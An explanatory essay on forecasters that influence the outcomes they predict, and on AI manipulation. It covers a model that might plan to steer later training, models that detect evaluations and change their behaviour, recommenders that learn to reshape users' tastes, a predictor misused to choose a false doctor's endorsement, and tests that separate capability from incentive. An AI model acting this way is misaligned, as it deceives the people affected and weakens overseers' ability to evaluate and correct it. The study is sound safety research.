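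The guardrail and the limit on total risk both measure harm against saying nothing. After retraining, that comparison starts from the world as the previous predictor left it, so small increases in risk that each stay within the limit can add up across generations, just as they can across monthly forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the dataset to be neutral, chosen to find out what is true. Developers could break this condition without changing the training code, for example by leaving out records from a year in which the forecasts turned out badly. The paper excludes deliberate attacks on data selection from its scope and leaves for future work whether its guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

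Users and markets are a bigger gap because they are outer loops that no developer controls. Suppose two companies sell diet forecasters built on the same predictor, with scaffolds that differ only in which self-consistent answer they release. One publishes a squared error of 0.25 and the other 0.09. Customers buy the second, the first company goes out of business, and newcomers copy the survivor's rule. Each scaffold followed explicit, audited criteria, as required by the proposal, but customers chose between the criteria by squared error, which is lower when readers are more predictable. The proposal's rules on selection do not cover this case.

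### Could a model plan for later runs?

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues involved no planning. Their simplest learners had one or two parameters, far too few to represent a future training run. The outer loop still found strategies that gave up present accuracy for later gain. Someone who studies only the finished model may therefore find it hard to tell whether such a strategy came from selection or from planning.

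Real planning would need a model that has a preference about what later models learn, knows roughly how its answers reach them, and is willing to be less accurate now. Drift reduces how much accuracy the model would have to give up. In the example with two settling points, suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and a model wants the success rate to reach 0.9. Announcing 0.71 for a single year would raise the success rate to about 0.79, and ordinary retraining would then raise the forecast to 0.9 and keep it there. Later models would be accurate and would not need the same preference.

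In the Scientist AI design, training on fixed data does not reward such a push. Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder. The push would also show up as a disagreement with the records, which support 0.5. Training could still produce a preference for the push by accident, and in that case the argument again depends on dangerous predictors being rare.

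Systems trained by other methods offer less reassurance. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which language models could tell when they were being evaluated, and possibly when they were being trained, and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. Planning would need this ability, among others, but the studies are not evidence that a predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues propose would be disposed to use it.

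### Freeze, filter, mark or compare

The simplest policy is never to refresh the training data. This prevents a model from learning from its predecessor's effects, but its forecasts become outdated. If a cheap new drug made dieting much easier, a forecaster trained on last decade's records would keep predicting 0.2. Developers can partly compensate by including new information in the question, but that information may reflect earlier answers. If each question includes the success rate of last year's readers, the forecasts can still move from 0.2 to 0.32 and on towards 0.5, even though the model's parameters never change. Krueger and colleagues also warn that training on data collected beforehand is a common but potentially brittle way of hiding an incentive, because practitioners who don't know it has this effect may change the set-up and reveal the incentive.

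Qiu and colleagues cite work showing that models deteriorate when they train on text that models wrote, and filtering out AI output can remove some of that text. A filter cannot easily remove the predictor's influence on Ines, because she writes her own messages and eats her own dinners. A developer could drop the records of everybody who had read a forecast, but the remaining records would describe people who don't consult forecasters. If 95 per cent of households used one, she would throw away nineteen records in twenty and learn only about an unusual minority.

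Marking the data by origin keeps the records and adds which forecast each person had read. Changes in the outcomes can then be used to estimate how people react to forecasts. In the first example, the records would show that 32 per cent succeeded after a forecast of 0.2 and 39.2 per cent after a forecast of 0.32. If nothing else changed between the two years and the reaction function is a straight line, those figures determine that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The predictor could then report the self-consistent answer, 0.5, without a decade of retraining. It could also report what would have happened after a different announcement, which cannot be worked out from data collected before the forecaster was introduced.

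Marking records would also weaken the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. Suppose the round trip multiplies recycled confidence by 1.21, and the AI learns to recognise and ignore a fifth of the confidence that users had borrowed from it. The factor falls to about 0.97, which is below the threshold. But influence also spreads by routes nobody records. Ines may mention her forecast to her sister, who has never used the system but then starts a diet. And if the system gives high forecasts mainly to determined people, marked records have the same weakness as any record of old forecasts, so developers would still need the small experiments that Bengio and colleagues propose.

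The last option is to retrain on new data but choose between models using only old records. This stops developers from selecting for influence, because no candidate's effects appear in the old records. It does not stop drift, and it favours models that describe the world as it was before the forecaster. On records from that time, a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.16 (lower is better), one of 0.5 scores 0.25 and one of 0.9 scores 0.65, even though people who read a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9 now succeed at that rate.

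It may be better to score all candidates on the same marked records, drawn in equal numbers from the readers of each earlier forecaster. For each record, a candidate would estimate how likely the person was to succeed, given the forecast she read. If half the records come from readers who saw 0.5 and half from readers who saw 0.9, two predictors that both know the reaction function will each score 0.17. Neither gains from having had the more predictable readers, because both are scored on the same cases. This method borrows the idea behind context swapping and may share its weakness, because a model fitted to one population can score poorly on another for reasons unrelated to its quality.

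Developers can adopt such a rule themselves, but customers will still see the published track records. A regulator or trade body could require companies to publish scores on a common set of cases. It could also ask for scores on events that forecasts cannot affect, such as the weather, although a system that predicts rain well may be poor at predictions about diets.

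## The ability to manipulate and the reason to do it

A forecaster scored on marked records gains nothing from having predictable readers, but to do well on those records it must learn how people react to forecasts. If gloomy forecasts made households give up, an accurate forecaster will have learned that. The rules that remove its incentive to influence people therefore don't remove its *manipulation capability*, the ability to find words or actions that would change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Someone who wanted Ines to abandon her diet could ask the forecaster what to tell her.

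### Four criteria for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible definitions of manipulation using four criteria. A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. This is looser than requiring every optimal policy to change the person. The system has *intent* if an observer can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. *Harm*, on one account the paper discusses, means she would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

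A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others, as these made-up cases show.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep a gloomy forecaster because its discouraged readers were easy to predict | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tutoring program plans exercises to make a pupil enjoy mathematics, as she asked | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A meal service openly refuses to deliver Ines's groceries until she buys a dessert subscription | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
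| An untrained assistant, choosing messages at random, happens to send a false warning that frightens Ines out of eating lunch | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when a person knows about it and agrees to it, as the pupil does, and coercion when she knows about it but does not agree, as with the meal service. The gloomy forecaster is harder to classify. If manipulation requires intent, the forecaster is not manipulating anyone, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. If manipulation does not require intent, it also includes a harmful message that a system tried once while exploring.

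Covertness is difficult to measure too, because asking people whether a system changed their minds can prompt them to say yes. Influence can also be covert without lies. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. Some open tactics also look manipulative. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, and they count appeals to guilt even if the person notices them.

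### Capability and incentive in four combinations

| | Changing people does not improve the score | Changing people improves the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot find what would change them** | A rain forecaster trained on weather records | A new recommender, scored on a year of clicks, that has not yet learned how its videos affect tastes |
| **Can find what would change them** | A diet forecaster trained on frozen data that includes people's reactions to forecasts | Bob's recommender, which has learned that conspiracy theories make him easier to please |

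More data or a larger model may be enough to make the new recommender like Bob's, even if its objective stays the same. The diet forecaster can become dangerous if someone else supplies a goal, with no change to the forecaster itself.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people usually has little to gain from trying to change them, so growing capability can create an incentive to do so. Training that rewards influence can also build the ability to influence people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Post-training, which for some models aimed explicitly at persuasion, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent.

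### What persuasion experiments have measured

Experiments on persuasion give the system a goal and measure how well the system reaches it, so they show what it can do when asked, but not whether it would try to persuade anyone unasked.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far between AI and human persuaders. In its experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how many more points, on average, participants moved towards the persuader's side than the control group did.

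| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | How much further the AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

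The debaters had chosen the issues, been paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see how it would have replied at any point in their old conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

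These shifts are changes in stated attitudes, and most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation with the AI therefore had a small effect that lasted for months, but the researchers did not measure the effect of regular conversations.

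In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants made a new decision about donating, neither effect was detectable.

Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with people for about seven minutes about a real petition. Signing it meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI versions that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures.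 Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

The gains in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who did not. So an AI may change what Ines does without changing what she wants. If she already means to eat less sugar, a good message might get her to throw out her biscuits tonight. The petition study measured outcomes right after the conversation, and signing takes little effort. The paper lists dieting among the higher-stakes behaviours that still need testing.

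### What developers test before release

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, moving money into a riskier fund or promoting one of two food supplements. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, and told the other to pursue its goal without deceiving people. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

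Participants stated a belief or preference before and after, then chose whether to commit themselves further, for example by giving up part of a bonus. The commitments felt real to participants but had no later consequences, because the funds, supplements and charities were invented. The study measured everything within the session.

On public policy, the model told to manipulate used a tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version. Yet the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally, and both did better than the cards. In the financial task, the model told to manipulate did better only at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. In the health task, it reversed more beliefs than the other version or the cards. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change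 people's minds. A count of manipulative phrases is therefore weak evidence of how much a system can influence people.

The company also uses these tests to decide whether a model has reached a critical capability level, a threshold in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model stayed below this threshold. The report found the model more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and says it covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

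Other evaluations show the difference between what a model can do and what it will do on request. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of whether models could plan and run a political influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards and training in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. The tests measured task completion, not changes in anyone's beliefs, and Anthropic adds that the models would still need substantial human direction.

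Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, measured only models' willingness to persuade. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that refuses still has the capability, and anyone who can remove its safeguards can use it. Refusal is also weak evidence about incentives, since a model that refuses to write propaganda may still flatter its users because their ratings rewarded flattery.

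### When someone else supplies the goal

Suppose a company wants Ines to subscribe to a weekly dessert box and has access to a goal-free predictor that knows her records. One program drafts 500 messages. Another asks the predictor, for each message m, for

Q(Ines subscribes | do(she reads m))

and sends her the message with the highest probability. Without a message, the estimate is 2 per cent. Most drafts bring it to 3 or 4 per cent, but one, which falsely claims that her doctor recommends the box, brings it to 22 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

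All 500 answers can be honest and correct. The predictor has no preference about whether she subscribes, and a few lines of code in the scaffold make the choice. But together the predictor and the scaffold act as an agent that pursues the company's goal, and better predictions make that agent better at manipulation. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees do not cover such misuse.

The guardrail could help if its designers had specified the dessert subscription as a harm, because the false message raises the log-odds of subscribing by about 2.6, far above a threshold such as 0.1. But a guardrail that checks only for hospital stays would not flag the subscription. The company could also remove the guardrail if it ran the predictor on its own computers.

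Well-meaning users can also get bad results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses a predictor trained to forecast what cameras will show. Someone who used it to choose the action that led to the largest number of happy people on camera might get an action after which people only look happy. Ines's doctor could make the same mistake by choosing the message after which Ines is most likely to *report* keeping to her diet. That message might shame her into lying. The predictor would have answered the doctor's question correctly, and the mistake would be using Ines's report as a measure of what she eats.

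### A predictor that writes in someone else's voice

A language model trained only to predict text can produce manipulation without anyone searching for it, because its training data includes manipulation in novels, advertisements and scam letters. Given the opening of a dishonest salesman's letter, an accurate predictor continues in his voice. Carroll and colleagues note that developers would find it hard to filter manipulation out of the training data because it can be subtle.

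The predictor's training score depends on how well its text matches the original letter, regardless of whether any reader believes it. By the criteria above, the predictor has an incentive to write manipulative text in that setting, because doing so raises its score, but no incentive to influence anyone. Intent is harder to judge, because a good imitation of a salesman adapts when the customer hesitates, which looks like planning from the outside.

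*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world and author produced the text. Suppose Ines types "Advice on cutting down sugar:" and, in the training data, nutritionists wrote 90 per cent of the texts that begin this way and dessert sellers 10 per cent. One continuation in ten would read as a seller's. If the text goes on to say that she deserves a treat, which sellers say five times as often as nutritionists, the probability of a seller rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 per cent. The next sentence will probably try harder to persuade her to buy dessert, although the model gains nothing from the sale.

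The paper applies the same argument to models that write out their reasoning step by step. Trusting those steps requires believing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at each one. The paper also notes that a predictor that would never seize resources to improve its predictions might still describe doing so if it were predicting an agent that would.

Contextualization addresses this danger by having the predictor estimate whether a claim is true instead of continuing the speaker's text. But a user can still ask which letter a skilled salesman would most probably send to Ines. If the predictor ranks drafts by that probability, the top one may be one she ought not to receive.

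### Withholding knowledge or removing the gain

Designers can limit what a system knows about people, or they can limit what it gains from influencing them.

An assistance-game agent needs some model of people to do its job. If Ines's assistant had no model of how her answers depend on her tastes, it could not learn her tastes by asking what she wants for dinner.

A designer might let the assistant know about food and plain answers but nothing about pressure. This would remove much of its ability to plan manipulation, but it would also keep the assistant from recognising influence it exerts by accident, such as when it asks a leading question.

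The alternative is to limit what the assistant gains by changing her preferences. It can then still understand her, but its objective has to exclude some ways of helping her, such as teaching her to like vegetables.

Without a model of people, a predictor would be limited in different ways. One trained only on physics or protein structures can be very useful, but it could not forecast Ines's diet, an election or the startup. It also could not estimate how people would react to its answers, so the scaffold could not look for a self-consistent answer, and the guardrail would miss any harm caused by a reader's reaction.

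Removing the gain from manipulation harms a predictor's performance less than an agent's, because a predictor can be accurate without benefiting from particular outcomes. Its developers give up training it directly on the results of its current answers, so it is somewhat less up to date. But this protection does not stop a company from using the predictor to manipulate people for its own goals.

Withholding only personal details sacrifices less, but the evidence on whether it would work is mixed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues attributed more of an AI's persuasiveness to post-training and prompting than to personalization, so a system that knows a subject well could persuade Ines without her records. But Akbulut and colleagues cite another study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Ines's case may also differ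 from a political argument, because a message about her own doctor needs to draw on her records.

For an assistant, removing the gain from manipulation looks like the better main protection, because the assistant needs to understand people. For a predictor, the choice should depend on its job. A predictor that answers questions about materials does not need data on how people react to messages, but one that forecasts human affairs does, so its owners have to control who can ask it questions and what those people can do with the answers.

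### Holding ability fixed

A test can separate capability from incentive by changing only whether influence can raise the reward. Suppose researchers give two copies of one chatbot the same amount of training. One copy's reward is the rating a person gives after ten messages, so influencing her early on can raise it. The other copy gets a separate rating for each message from someone who has read none of the earlier ones. The researchers then measure how well each copy persuades people when asked and how much it influences them when not asked. If the copies are equally persuasive when asked, a difference in unrequested influence would point to the incentive.

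The check on ability matters because rewarding influence may also make the first copy more persuasive. If it does, the researchers would have to compare the copies earlier in training, when they are still equally persuasive.

Some existing experiments come close to separating the ability to manipulate people from the reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues compared the same learners with and without an outer loop, and the MONA experiments changed whether a model got credit for later results while keeping the rewards the same. Neither used real people. Akbulut and colleagues used the same model throughout, but they gave it a hidden goal in both conditions and varied only the instructions about tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work in which agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs during ordinary advice conversations. That work shows what an agent can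 do with a goal it already has, but not whether training would give it one.

Predictors allow a simpler test. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking a predictor what would happen if people ignored its output. Researchers could similarly ask a system the same question twice, telling it once that people will follow its answer and once that they will ignore it, and compare the answers. The question must be about something the answer cannot change. A difference in forecasts about the startup would prove nothing, because even an honest forecast depends on whether investors will read it.

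Suppose researchers ask a system whether Ines's blood sugar was high in a test last December, and the records support a probability of 0.6. They choose at random whether to tell it that nobody will read the answer, that a clinic will enrol Ines in a programme if the answer is above 0.5, or that the clinic will enrol her if the answer is below 0.5. Because the choice is random, it gives no information about her blood sugar, so a predictor with no stake in whether she is enrolled should answer 0.6 each time.

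| What the researchers say about the answer | No stake | Favours enrolling her | More cautious when the answer matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will read it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.5 means she enrols | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Below 0.5 means she enrols | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Reversing the clinic's rule tests whether a system favours enrolment or only has a habit of hedging. A text predictor may hedge when the stakes are high because human writers do, and it would then hedge in the same direction under both rules. A system that favoured enrolment would move its answer in opposite directions under the two rules.

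Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a capable system might not believe the researchers or might realise it was being tested. It might also care about outcomes that the questions don't mention. None of the persuasion experiments or developers' evaluations described here included such a test, but researchers could already run it on ordinary language models, before and after training on human ratings. If the answers followed the clinic's rule only after that training, the ratings would be the likely cause.
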